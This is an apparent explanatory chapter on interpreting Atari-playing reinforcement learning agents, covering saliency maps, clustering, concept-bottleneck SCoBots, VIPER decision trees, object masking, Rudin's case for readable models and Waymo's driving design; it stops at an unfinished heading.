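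### Blurring one patch at a time

The simplest saliency map uses the *gradient*, which measures how much the agent's output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) found gradient maps hard to interpret, perhaps because the gradient can point towards screens that look unlike any in the game. The paper instead removed a little information from one part of the screen and measured how much the output changed.

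For each location (i, j), their program makes an altered screen:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + B × M

I is the current screen, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a round mask centred on (i, j), with all multiplication done pixel by pixel. The mask is 1 at its centre and falls to about 0.14 ten pixels away, so only the area around (i, j) becomes blurred. If the ball is there, its pixels spread out and its position becomes uncertain. The saliency of the location is

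S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of scores that the network gives the actions before it converts them into probabilities. The double bars and the square mean that the program adds up the squared differences. It does this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80 by 80 screen, and enlarges the result to cover the game. The network also estimates the value of each screen, and using that estimate in place of u gives a second map.

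Here are some invented scores for one Pong screen:

| Blurred patch | Up | Stay | Down | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | |
| Background | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| Ball | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Opponent's paddle | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score digits | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Blurring the ball weakens the preference for "up" and blurring the opponent's paddle strengthens it, but the two have the same saliency because squaring removes the sign of the change. The digits have the highest saliency, yet blurring them raises all three scores equally, which doesn't change the action probabilities. "Up" is the best action in every row.

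### What the maps seemed to show

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders for 40 million frames each and made saliency videos of their play. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching ordinary video, the researchers thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. The saliency maps showed that the agent's own paddle was salient while the ball approached, but the ball was not. After the shot, almost all the saliency was on the ball. The researchers concluded instead that the agent was exploiting the game's lack of randomness with a precise series of moves and had overfitted to this one opponent.

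They may be right, but the map fits another explanation too. These agents have a memory of earlier frames, and the program blurs only the newest one. If the ball's position is still in the network's memory, hiding the ball for one frame would change little. Sticky actions would help distinguish the two explanations, because they disrupt a memorized series of moves.

In Space Invaders, a single alien became salient in the policy map, then in the value map, and then the agent shot it. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent picked out targets instead of spraying shots at dense groups. In Breakout, the far left of the wall became salient in the value map within 20 frames and stayed salient for the next 70. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

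The maps also helped to find a fault. For several weak Ms. Pac-Man agents, saliency was high on the corridors but not on the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, and they noticed that an agent loses no points when a ghost catches it.

The researchers' best evidence comes from agents they deliberately trained to overfit. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded a strong agent's most likely move, and trained new agents to imitate that strong agent. Control agents had the same training with random hint pixels. After 3 million frames, both kinds scored at or above the human baseline. The researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the two kinds' saliency maps clearly differed in all three games.

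They then showed videos of one overfitted and one control agent playing Breakout to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. Only 35.5% chose the control agent after watching ordinary video, compared with 58.1% after seeing the maps. About a quarter still chose the overfitted agent.

This experiment shows that the method can find a planted cue. It was an easy case, though, because the hint pixels stayed in one place and had no role in the game. A more natural shortcut, such as following the opponent's paddle in Pong, involves an object that a good player might also watch.

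### Sorting the network's activity into clusters

Saliency maps describe one screen at a time. To get an overview of a whole policy, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied how a trained DQN groups the situations it meets. They recorded the 512 values of its last hidden layer in 120,000 game situations and used a standard compression method to reduce these to 50 numbers per situation. They then used t-SNE to plot each situation as a point on a flat map, placing situations with similar values close together.

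The points formed clusters, but the network's activity alone didn't show what the clusters represented. Zahavy and colleagues therefore wrote programs to extract features from each game and coloured the points by the values of those features. For Breakout, the features were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks and whether a tunnel was open. They wrote that such features are very powerful but "require manual work". After training, the researchers still had to describe the game to understand an agent that had learned from pixels without that description.

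The colours made DQN's tunnel strategy in Breakout recognizable. While digging the tunnel, the agent moves among three clusters that differ in the ball's position and direction, and it leaves them only when the tunnel is open. In Seaquest, the clusters differed mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had picked up a diver. The agent never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six, and having a diver did not raise its value estimates. In Pacman, the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order.

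Zahavy and colleagues also condensed each policy into a much smaller decision process:

1. They describe each situation by its two map coordinates and DQN's value estimate.
2. A clustering program sorts the situations into 15 to 25 groups. It compares a short stretch of play around each situation with the centre of each group, so that consecutive situations tend to stay together.
3. Each group becomes one state of the small process, and each move from one group to another becomes a "skill".
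4. The program counts how often each move happens and averages how long it takes and how much reward it brings.

Suppose the agent leaves a group 100 times, 70 times for a second group, 26 for a third and 4 for a fourth. The summary has two arrows, labelled 0.70 and 0.26, because the program omits moves with a probability below 0.1. A version of the Bellman equation then gives each group a value. These values were close to DQN's estimates, and none of 10,000 random groupings did better on the researchers' criteria.

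The summary reproduces the network's values fairly well, but this does not show that the names people give the groups are correct. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), a related work in progress, builds such summaries without any game-specific programming, but a person still has to look at the screens in each group and decide what they have in common. Even if a group contains only screens with low oxygen, the agent may be responding to something else that those screens share.

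### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers were using saliency maps. They searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of map and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 claims treated the salient areas as the agent's focus. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. The eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about the kill shot and the tunnelling mode, had none.

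Some of the claims would be hard to test. Zahavy and colleagues wrote of one Seaquest map that the network noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. Another claim is that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance", based on saliency moving from the cars to the counter when only 13 cars remain to be passed. One could test more modest claims, such as that the Seaquest agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies, or that the Enduro agent drives differently when someone changes the counter.

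Two of the three tested claims came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected from the maps that their agents were memorizing positions. They confirmed this by changing the games. When they put an extra pellet beside a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual path, the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them.

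### Changing the game under the map

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the game and check whether the relationship between the parts still holds.

Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games, lets a program change the game's internal state by moving any object or altering the score. The game then draws the new screen itself. Greydanus's blur, by contrast, creates a screen that the game would never draw, so the network's response to it may reveal little about normal play. Changing the state has its own risk, because moving the player to test the effect of one enemy also changes the player's distance from all the others.

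Researchers trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and made gradient maps, blur maps, and object maps for each. The object maps measure the effect of painting over a whole object.

The first test concerned the claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the tunnel itself caused the saliency, moving the whole wall sideways should move the salient area with it. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, and a general concept of a tunnel cannot explain it. Atrey and colleagues did not count how often the agent hit the ball into the moved tunnels, so the test is better evidence about the saliency map than about the agent's aim.

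In Amidar, the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways while leaving the rest of the game alone:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
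- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

The researchers ran each version 50 times and followed the first 1,000 steps. All four changes hurt the agent's play to some degree, usually because it died early, so the score the map had highlighted did matter. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as before in every version, whether the agent was playing well or badly. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from −0.10 to 0.29, so someone with only the map could not have predicted which false score would hurt play the most.

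The last test checked whether enemies were more salient when they were near the player, as they seemed to be in the maps. This would make sense if the agent had learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency for five enemies over 1,000 frames, and then moved the enemies nearer or farther away. The table gives the range of correlations, where a negative number means that nearer enemies are more salient.

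| Map | Ordinary play | Enemies moved |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blur | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 |

The blur maps show a weak relation to distance in ordinary play, but it nearly disappears when only distance changes, so something else that varies with distance during a game probably produced it. These maps are therefore not evidence that the agent avoids enemies, though it may still do so.

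Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful as an exploratory tool but should not count as explanations without an experiment to test them. Their results show that reasonable claims based on these maps can fail when tested, but not how often, because they studied only two games and one training algorithm.

### Sensitivity and reasons

A saliency map shows only how much a particular kind of change, at a particular place on a particular screen, alters the network's output. That is enough to raise suspicion that the agent relies on hint pixels or a displayed score.

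A saliency map does not identify the relation that the network computes. For example, two linear Pong agents could have weights of 0.010 and −0.010 on the gap between the ball and the paddle. The first tends to move towards the ball and the second away from it. Shifting the ball by one pixel changes their outputs by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their squared saliency is identical.

Low saliency is ambiguous too. If the network can infer the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, hiding one may have little effect because the other is still visible. Hiding both would reveal the dependence, but a researcher would have to think of testing them together.

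The map also does not explain why the agent came to depend on a region. The Amidar score rises as the game goes on, so the agent might use it to keep track of its place in a memorized route or to estimate how many points remain. The digits would be salient in both cases, and only changing them in a way that affects the two uses differently could show which explanation is right.

### Newer maps and the same test

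Beylier, Selder and colleagues come closest to what Atrey and colleagues asked for in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They add up the saliency over each object, which reduces a map to a few percentages they can compare between agents. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total saliency in DQN and a closely related algorithm, but only about 20% in PPO and another algorithm that trains a policy directly.

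This suggests that changing the bricks should hurt the first two agents more. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, DQN and its relative lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while the other two played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall and the score display affected none of the four agents. Three other saliency methods gave the same difference between the algorithms.

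They also trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls. In one version only the first ball affected the score, and in another the agent also earned a reward for hitting the second. They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach one ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, even after the balls swapped colours. The maps therefore predicted behaviour when the game was changed, but they show only which object matters, not why. The brick experiment doesn't reveal whether DQN uses the bricks to aim, to judge how far the game has progressed or for something else.

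Other recent methods train a second network to draw the map. VisionMask, which Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, introduced, produces a separate mask for every action. A mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the agent sees

s × m + r × (1 − m)

where s is the screen and r is a plain background. Training favours masks that are small and still lead the agent to the same action. It also pushes the agent towards choosing at random when it sees only what the mask left out.

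In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose its original action on 98.7% of screens masked by VisionMask, compared with 46.1% when Zuo and colleagues used Greydanus's maps as masks. In Seaquest, the figures were 99.6% and 44.6%. The comparison favours VisionMask because Greydanus's maps were not designed as masks. A high figure shows that the visible pixels are enough to produce the action. But the network that draws the masks sees the whole screen, so it could in principle learn to leave visible any pattern that triggers the original action, even if the agent normally relies on something else.

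Zuo and colleagues also removed highlighted objects from a few screens. Without the shark behind it, the Seaquest submarine stopped firing, and without a dangerous plant, Mario jumped right instead of moving left. These edits are more natural than a blur, since a screen with no shark could occur in the game. But they are selected examples that changed only the image, not the game itself, and they show only that the object mattered. Testing whether the agent fires because the shark is following it would require moving the shark to different places and recording when the firing stops. In a separate survey of 63 people, more than 89% found the maps helpful, but the survey did not measure whether the maps helped them predict the agent's actions.

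Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, build the mask into the agent. Overlapping convolution filters can shift a mask slightly to one side of its object, so their *interpretable feature extractor* begins with filters that do not overlap. It then gives each location a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies the features there by that weight before passing them to ordinary convolution layers. The agent learned about as well as one with a standard network, and the masks looked sharp in all 57 Atari games.

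In Pham and Cangelosi's method, the mask is part of the calculation, so a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing directly to later layers. This makes the mask better evidence of where the agent gets its information than a map made after training. But the mask does not show what the later layers do with that information, and those layers are as hard to interpret as before. Pham and Cangelosi cite Atrey and colleagues but judge the masks by eye, writing that they can "intuitively claim" clear and accurate results. They did not test the masks by changing the games.

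All these methods are hard to check because nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network in advance. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only where they had planted the cue themselves. Maier and colleagues propose testing explanation methods on the Atari console, whose workings are fully known. They rebuilt the console as software that lets gradient methods trace a pixel back to the memory and program code behind it, and its screens exactly match those of a standard emulator in 64 games. They have shown that gradients can follow the path from the joystick to the screen, but they have not yet used the console to compare saliency methods. A method that succeeds on the console could still fail on an agent, because engineers designed the console in separate parts with known functions, and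 a trained network may have no such parts.

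## Can an agent be built so that its reasons are readable?

Saliency maps are computed from a network that has already been trained. Another approach is to restrict the agent before training so that every quantity it can use has a name. A *concept bottleneck* is a stage in a model that lets through only named, human-readable quantities. Researchers first used concept bottlenecks to classify images. One part of the model computes attributes such as an object's colour, and another part chooses the class from those attributes alone.

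In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built Atari-playing agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). These agents reduce the screen to a list of objects, compute relations between those objects, and use a decision tree to choose an action.

### One decision in Skiing

In Skiing, the player steers downhill between pairs of flags. Suppose the skier is at horizontal position 60 and the next two flags are at 80 and 112.

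The agent first needs a list of objects. Each entry gives an object's type, current and previous positions, size, colour and, for some objects, the direction it faces. In these experiments, OCAtari supplied the list.

A fixed set of functions that people wrote before training then turns the list into relations. These include the distance between two objects along each axis, an object's speed, and the point on one object's path nearest to another object. For the skier and the left flag, the horizontal distance is 80 − 60 = 20 pixels.

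During training, a small neural network with two layers of 64 units receives these numbers and learns with PPO which action to take. Its hidden units, unlike its inputs, have no names, so after training the researchers copy the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game. In the Skiing decision that Delfosse and colleagues show, the tree moves right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels to the right of the skier. This is sensible because the skier has to pass between the flags.

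### Copying a network into a tree with VIPER

The simplest way to make the copy is to record the network's play and fit a tree to its choices. A standard fitting program tries every quantity and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the recorded actions, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. A tree made this way tends to fail after its first small mistake, because it ends up in a position that the network would never have reached, and the recording contains no example of what to do there.

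An older method called DAgger deals with this by letting the tree play:

1. The network plays some games, and the program fits a first tree to its choices.
2. The tree plays some games, mistakes included.
3. For every position the tree reached, the network supplies the action it would have taken.
4. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree and returns to step 2. At the end it keeps the best tree.

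VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adds a measure of how much each decision matters. It draws its training examples in proportion to

weight(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the difference between the network's values for the best and worst actions. Suppose the ball in Pong is still far away and the values for up, stay and down are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. The weight is only 0.01, because the choice hardly matters yet. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.70, −0.20 and −0.90, which gives a weight of 1.60. The program draws the second position 160 times as often, so the tree spends its tests on the moments that decide points. If the network outputs action probabilities, as it does with PPO, VIPER uses their logarithms as values.

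With this weighting, a tree with 769 nodes, each either a test or a final action, won every point in Atari Pong. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. VIPER needed only 127 nodes for an average score of 20 instead of 21.

These Pong trees copied a DQN that played from the screen, but their inputs described only the ball and the agent's paddle. A tree can evidently match a network's score without the same information, so reading the tree is not a reliable way to learn how the network plays. A SCoBot avoids this problem because its tree replaces the network, so people can read the same tests that choose the action.

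A tree's simple tests also make it possible to prove things about how it behaves. Bastani and colleagues built a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and a 31-node tree played it perfectly in trials. A proof program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the program proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. The proof needs an exact description of how the ball moves, which the researchers did not have for the Atari game.

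### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and pixel agents for 20 million frames, a tenth as many as DQN, with three runs per game. For the guided SCoBots, they removed inputs they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards of their own. The last column shows pixel agents in an older version of the test, which has no sticky actions and clips rewards.

| Game | Random | Pixel PPO | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Pixel PPO, older test |
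|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 23 | 102 | 107 | 137 | 51 |
| Boxing | 0 | 90 | 97 | 69 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 13,297 |
| Pong | −21 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | −24 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

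Under equal conditions, the unguided SCoBots had higher average scores than the pixel agents in seven games, although in several the lead was smaller than the spread between runs. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots are competitive, but the pixel agents in this comparison were rather weak. In the older test, similar pixel agents scored about twice as much as SCoBots in Asterix and more than three times as much in Kangaroo. Part of that difference comes from an easier game, and part may come from clipping, which the researchers switched off for both kinds of agent in the main comparison.

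Guidance helped most in Skiing, where the game reports missed gates only at the end. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the flags, and the agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there. After they also rewarded speed, it skied down the slope and scored fairly close to the reference human's −4,336. In Boxing, guidance lowered the score.

### The Pong shortcut

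The unguided SCoBot was good at Pong. But in the position that Delfosse and colleagues examined, its decision tree showed that it chose its move based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

The opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a short delay. When a random agent played for 100,000 frames, the heights of the paddle and the ball, recorded every tenth frame, had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide than the ball itself. In ordinary play, an agent can therefore do well by keeping level with the other paddle, like the invented linear agent whose two gaps were always equal.

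The researchers tested this by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing as before. The SCoBot, the pixel-trained PPO agent and several DQN agents all fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps had marked the ball and both paddles as important, as one would expect from an agent that plays sensibly. The maps did include the opponent, but they didn't show that the agent could not play without seeing it.

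An agent might also fail against an invisible opponent simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. A second altered game, Lazy Enemy, is a better test because everything stays visible. The opponent stands still after returning the ball and starts moving again only when the agent has hit it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* reports that a network given a list of objects went from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21 in this version. That agent had no decision tree, so the shortcut cannot come from copying the network into a tree. Pixel-trained agents evidently differ in how much they depend on the opponent, since PPO fell from 21 to −4 while C51 still scored 18.

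To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. The new agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, about the same as before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. It won by returning steep shots that the opponent rarely reached.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, made the repair without retraining. Their method, INTERPRETER, turns a decision tree into a short Python program. One of the six tests in their Pong program used the opponent's vertical position. When they replaced this with the ball's, the program played the ordinary game as well as before and no longer collapsed against the lazy opponent.

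The readable features let people notice the shortcut and remove it, but did not prevent it. The designers had included the opponent's position as an input, whereas Bastani and colleagues had left it out, so their tree could not have used it. Someone could have found the same weakness in a pixel agent by hiding the opponent, but they would have needed a reason to try that, which the tree that revealed the shortcut supplied.

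A readable policy helps less when the reward itself is wrong. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and free her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents stay there. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the guided SCoBots then finished the level every time. Named objects made this reward easy to write, but a person still had to know the purpose of the game.

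Kohler and colleagues fixed a similar fault in Seaquest, where the score gave the agent too little reason to bring divers to the surface. They added one line at the start of the program to send the submarine up when it is carrying a diver. The agent then rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

### How large a tree can people read?

A person can explain any one move of the 769-node Pong tree by following at most 16 tests. Understanding the whole policy is harder, and some trees are much larger. Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to reach a score of 4,014 on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, slightly below the network's 4,189. Kohler and colleagues therefore distinguish trees whose decisions someone can trace from trees a person could work through unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees, though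 much smaller than DAgger's, are still larger than their scores require.

Trees grow large partly because each test normally uses a single quantity. Suppose the rule is "move up if the ball is higher than the paddle", with heights from 0 to 150 pixels. A tree that cannot subtract has to approximate this rule in steps. It could sort the paddle's height into 15 bands of 10 pixels, which takes 14 tests, and then compare the ball's height with the middle of each band, which takes 15 more. With 29 tests in total, the tree can still be off by 5 pixels. Given the difference between the two heights as an input, it needs one test and makes no error.

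Relations provide such differences in a SCoBot. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, but the networks did clearly worse only in Seaquest, because a network can compute a subtraction without them. INTERPRETER instead lets every test compare two quantities. It also discards quantities that never change, which reduced the inputs for Seaquest from 172 to 54. Its programs of at most 64 nodes matched or beat the networks they copied on six of eight Atari games. No program of this size could match the network in Tennis or make two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper, move properly.

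Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate several kinds of readable Pong agent, and INTERPRETER's programs got the highest ratings. These ratings measure how clear a policy seems to practitioners, not whether they can predict what the agent will do in a new position.

### What has to be on the list

A SCoBot can use only what its designers thought to include. If they leave out the oxygen level in Seaquest, the agent can't learn to surface before its air runs out, however long it trains. Ms. Pac-Man poses a different problem, because its maze is hard to describe as objects with positions and speeds. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of representation there, perhaps with a pathfinding method.

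The list also has to be accurate, and OCAtari's is close to perfect. To imitate a poorer detector, the researchers hid each object 5% of the time and shifted positions at random, typically by about three pixels. The agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. They ran this test on the network version of SCoBots, so it does not show whether trees are equally robust to noise.

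Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced OCAtari with a detector that learns from the screen. *Neurosymbolic* means that the agent combines neural networks with explicit symbols, here objects and if-then rules. One network learns to find objects without labels by reconstructing the picture from a background and separate foreground parts. A second program groups the objects by appearance, and a third follows them from frame to frame so the agent can compute their speeds. PPO then trains a network on the relations, and another program converts that network into rules that vote on each action. The agent turns screen images into joystick actions, but its designers train the parts separately, so this is not strictly end-to-end learning.

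This design makes it possible to measure how much performance is lost at each stage. The table shows the configuration that gave the best final agent in each game.

| Policy | Source of objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | None (pixels) | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Network | OCAtari | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network | Learned detector | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules | OCAtari | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules | Learned detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |

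In Boxing, using rules barely lowered the score when the object information was exact, but the learned detector lowered the network's score by 28 points, and combining the detector with rules lowered the score by 41. In Pong, the rules lowered the score more than the detector did. Each average comes from only five games, and other configurations did much worse. With a longer list of inputs, for example, the final Pong agent scored −7.6. In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the player. The researchers trained no agent for Skiing because its late rewards would have required additional techniques.

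The resulting rules are not easy to read either. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there are many of them, that their conditions are long, and that rules recommending different actions can apply to the same position.

### Hiding everything except the objects

OCCAM, the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, requires much less of the designer, who doesn't have to choose relations or decide which properties matter. It finds a rectangle around each object, blanks out the rest of the screen and gives the result to an ordinary convolutional network.

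The paper compares four versions. *Object masks* leave the objects' appearance unchanged. *Binary masks* turn every object into a white rectangle, and *class masks* give each type of object its own shade. *Planes* use a separate black-and-white picture for each type of object. All agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames, with three runs per game.

| Game | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Object list |
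|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −4 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 12 | −21 |
| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 360 | 271 | 380 | 49 |
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 520 | 449 | 526 | 199 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
| River Raid, new colours | 392 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 8,164 | 7,995 | 3,583 |

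Masks never lowered the score much in these games, and they more than doubled it in Ms. Pac-Man when the agent used planes, even though they remove the walls of the maze. Missing walls therefore can't fully explain why agents with object lists did badly in that game. A network can learn the layout of one maze from where its character gets stuck, and a picture may make that easier than a list of coordinates. All the agents did very poorly when moved to later mazes, which fits this explanation.

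The Pong results also suggest that designers can remove the shortcut without reading a policy or deleting the opponent from the input during training, since all four kinds of masked agent still scored 21 with the opponent invisible. The paper concludes that a symbolic list of objects is not necessary to solve the problem. It suggests that convolution favours things that are close together, so the network learns to use the ball as it approaches the paddle. But the pixel agent also uses convolution, and it failed against the lazy opponent, so removing the background must also have mattered in some way that the paper does not explain. The advantage of masking also varies. With sticky actions, agents using object masks scored 12 against the lazy opponent instead of 20, and those using class masks scored 3.

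OCCAM limits what the network can see, but it does not make the network's reasons readable. Someone looking at a masked screen can tell that the agent did not use the scenery, but not whether it followed the ball or the other paddle. Finding out requires changing the game, as with an ordinary pixel agent. The masks also do not protect against every change. In Freeway, the agent with binary masks normally scored 33 but scored 0 when all the cars stood still at the edge of the screen, leaving the road clear. The masks in these experiments also came from OCAtari, so someone had already done the work of locating the objects.

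### Must a readable model be less accurate?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a readable model doesn't have to be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, although people often assume it does. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

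A learning program found those rules by making the following sum as small as possible:

share of cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A similar penalty applied to VIPER's Pong trees could favour the 127-node tree that scores 20 over the 769-node tree that scores 21.

Rudin also explains why simple, accurate models should be common. Many problems have a large number of different models that are almost equally accurate, which statisticians call the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. Such a model may be hard to find, but it would be better than an unreadable model with an explanation attached. A perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, and an imperfect one is sometimes wrong without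 anyone knowing when.

Some of the Atari and robot results support Rudin. When Bastani and colleagues trained a tree directly to balance a pole on a moving cart, it scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts. VIPER copied a trained network's policy into a three-node tree, which scored 200. So a very simple policy existed, and the difficulty was in finding it. Bastani and colleagues similarly think networks in general do well because they are easier to train, not because only a network could represent the solution.

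The argument may not carry over to agents that learn from a screen. Rudin's claim is mainly about data that already have meaningful features, and pixel agents avoid the work of producing those features. Rudin admits that computer vision is harder, but points to networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. A person can see which parts such a network matched, but the network still learns the measure of similarity between them.

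COMPAS is also a poor test of whether networks need to be complicated. As Rudin notes, experts designed it without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owner published the formula. Its secrecy is a different problem from the complexity of a network with a million parameters.

The Rashomon set argument depends on limited data leaving room for many equally good models. An Atari agent can keep generating experience for as long as its designers run it, and in some tasks a single mistake has serious consequences, so there may be less room for simple approximations. INTERPRETER's failures in Tennis and with the two robots are consistent with this, although they show only that trees up to a certain size, fitted by one method, were not good enough. The gap is large at the top of the range, where BTR + RISE scored about 65 times as much as SCoBots at Asterix, though with ten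 times as much training and a better algorithm.

Pong's Rashomon set contains agents that follow the ball and agents that follow the other paddle, and they all win. Choosing a readable agent from the set doesn't prevent people from choosing the wrong one, as the first SCoBot showed, but it gives them a better chance of noticing. This is perhaps a stronger argument for Rudin's position than accuracy. Rudin describes the same benefit in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%, but by reading the models, people found errors in the data, and correcting them helped much more.

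Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing and more expert time, and argues that the extra effort is justified when mistakes ruin lives. That effort is usually not justified for an agent that plays an Atari game.

### Readable outputs in a self-driving car

In self-driving cars, mistakes matter and the input is mostly images. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network after finding it very hard to express human values as code.

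Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes a mixed design in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The parts of its model pass each other *embeddings*, long lists of unnamed learned numbers, and during training the error signal runs back through all the parts. The model also produces compact, structured descriptions of the scene, including objects, their attributes and the road layout. In a diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026), one part combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings, a second adds descriptions and rationales in words, and a third produces driving actions and predicts what other road users will do.

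This is looser than a SCoBot's bottleneck, because a SCoBot's tree receives only the named quantities, whereas Waymo's embeddings can carry information that is missing from the list of objects. The car can therefore use information that nobody thought to list, unlike an agent whose designer forgot the oxygen level. But a correct list is also weaker evidence about the car's reasons. A pedestrian missing from the list reveals an error, but even when the pedestrian is listed, engineers still have to test whether the car slowed down because of that person.

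Waymo presents its approach as a safety advantage. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that claim, and Understanding AI argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Tesla. Waymo's own research model EMMA plans a path directly from camera images and also outputs objects and parts of the road map. If a model outputs its object list alongside the path, deleting an object from that list may not change where the car goes, so engineers could not repair a learned shortcut the way Delfosse and colleagues did in Pong.

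## Can a network trained on pixels be taken apart after training?

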